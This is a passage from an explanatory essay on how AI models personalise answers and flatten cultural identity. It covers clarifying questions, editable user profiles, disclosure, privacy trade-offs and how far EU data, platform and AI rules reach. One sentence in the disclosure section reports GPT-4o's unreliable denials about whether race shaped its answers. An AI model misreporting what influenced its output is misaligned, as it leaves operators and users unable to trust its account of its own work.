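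In their paper on CALM, Shen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that makes a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, uncomfortable by recommending beef. But Varanasi also has a large Muslim minority, and a person's city doesn't determine their diet. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that predefined cultural dimensions may oversimplify, and they warn against using CALM as an adviser in sensitive contexts.

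### Asking, editing and disclosing

The assistant could ask the user in Varanasi what they eat. In the example of ten people and spicy food, answering 3 for everyone gave an average error of 1.2 points. Suppose the system first asks each person whether they like very spicy food. Those who would rate it 1 or 2 reply "no", those who would rate it 3 reply "somewhat", and the rest reply "yes". If the system then answers 1.5, 3 and 4.5 for these three groups, its average error falls to 0.4 points without using any information about where they live.

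Questions interrupt people, so a chatbot could ask one only when the likely answers would lead to different advice. It might ask what someone eats before suggesting a recipe, but it doesn't need to know an accountant's religion to explain depreciation. "Is there anything you don't eat?" is a better question than "Are you Muslim?" because it doesn't require anyone to disclose a religion, and it works for people with allergies too.

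Users could see a list of what the system has inferred and stored about them, with the source of each entry, and could correct, delete or restrict the use of any entry. The evidence that people want such control is indirect. In work by Kirk and colleagues, participants preferred personalisation based on their explicit input, and many edited their old instructions when they could. This suggests that people would use an editable profile, but it doesn't show that they would get better answers.

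Editing a profile helps only if the model's answers reflect the change, and in scripted chats they didn't always reflect even a stated gender. Deleting "Muslim" from a profile may also change little if the system can still retrieve last month's chat about Ramadan. An operator can test this by deleting an entry, repeating earlier requests and checking whether the answers match those for a user who never had the entry. Even if editing works, it doesn't help people who never open the settings page.

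Disclosure has a similar problem. The operator shouldn't rely on the model's own account for the note, given GPT-4o's unreliable denials about race. The software that assembles the prompt can accurately report that "keeps halal" was in it, but the operator would have to compare recipes generated with and without that entry to say that it changed the result. That could multiply the cost of each answer, so it may be practical only for a sample of requests or for important ones, such as advice on housing.

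All these controls need more data about a person to represent them better, which puts their privacy at greater risk. A profile detailed enough to show that a Nigerian woman's family dances to country music is also more useful to an advertiser or a thief. Adjusting the output afterwards has the same problem, since a calibrated list needs the user's history and the PromptShift reranker needs a recorded group.

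Collecting more personal data may not help much, since hundreds of extra answers about each person barely made digital twins more accurate. A single well-chosen question can be more useful than a long record. The system could also delete the answer after planning a meal, but a woman who keeps halal might then have to repeat herself every evening.

### What EU law covers

Four EU rules come closest to regulating how systems categorise people. Two are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One is in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and one is in the AI Act.

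| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data (GDPR, Article 9) | Explicit consent or another legal exception before using data that reveal such things as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation | Age, gender, region and most tastes |
| Automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Limits on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan | Playlists, recipes and most advice |
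| Recommenders (Digital Services Act, Article 38) | At least one option without profiling, on platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU | Smaller services, and whether either option is any good |
| Biometric categorisation (AI Act, Article 5) | A ban, with narrow exceptions, on using biometric data such as faces to infer a person's race, religion, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Guesses from names, ordinary text or viewing history |

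In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule on sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. A company that infers users' religion from their chats and stores it therefore needs a legal exception. The rule doesn't cover a profile sentence giving a user's gender and age.

The option without profiling could make flattening worse, because a platform can meet the requirement with a list of whatever is most popular. In the Netflix research, a popularity ranking led to less diverse viewing than personalised recommendations did.

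White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the amendments ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many obligations for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, now start in 2027 or 2028. The amendments also widen the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, which matters because nobody can check whether a hiring tool treats Muslims worse without knowing which applicants are Muslim.

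Changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it no longer gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that rewording. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will next negotiate with each other, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

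Most flattening falls outside all four rules because they regulate certain kinds of data and decisions, not how well an output represents people. A request for a picture of Finland may involve no personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but that wouldn't have helped someone in Mukunda's position, since the stored note already had his wife's real name. A law against narrow depictions would also need some authority to decide what an adequate picture of Finland contains, and Finns may disagree about that.

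In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument from human rights law. They start from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognise everyone's right to take part in cultural life. They argue that cultural rights protect communities' heritage as well as individual expression, and that AI regulation has paid these rights too little attention. This argument applies well to harms that no single decision causes, such as a language becoming less useful because AI tools handle it badly. They also argue that developing AI can be a way to exercise cultural rights, for example when people build translation models for endangered languages.

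The Covenant places its duties on states, so it gives users no direct claim against a chatbot company. It also protects people who disagree about their own culture. For example, a Hakka novelist might want a writing tool that tolerates invented spellings while a language committee wants a single standard, and both could appeal to Article 15.
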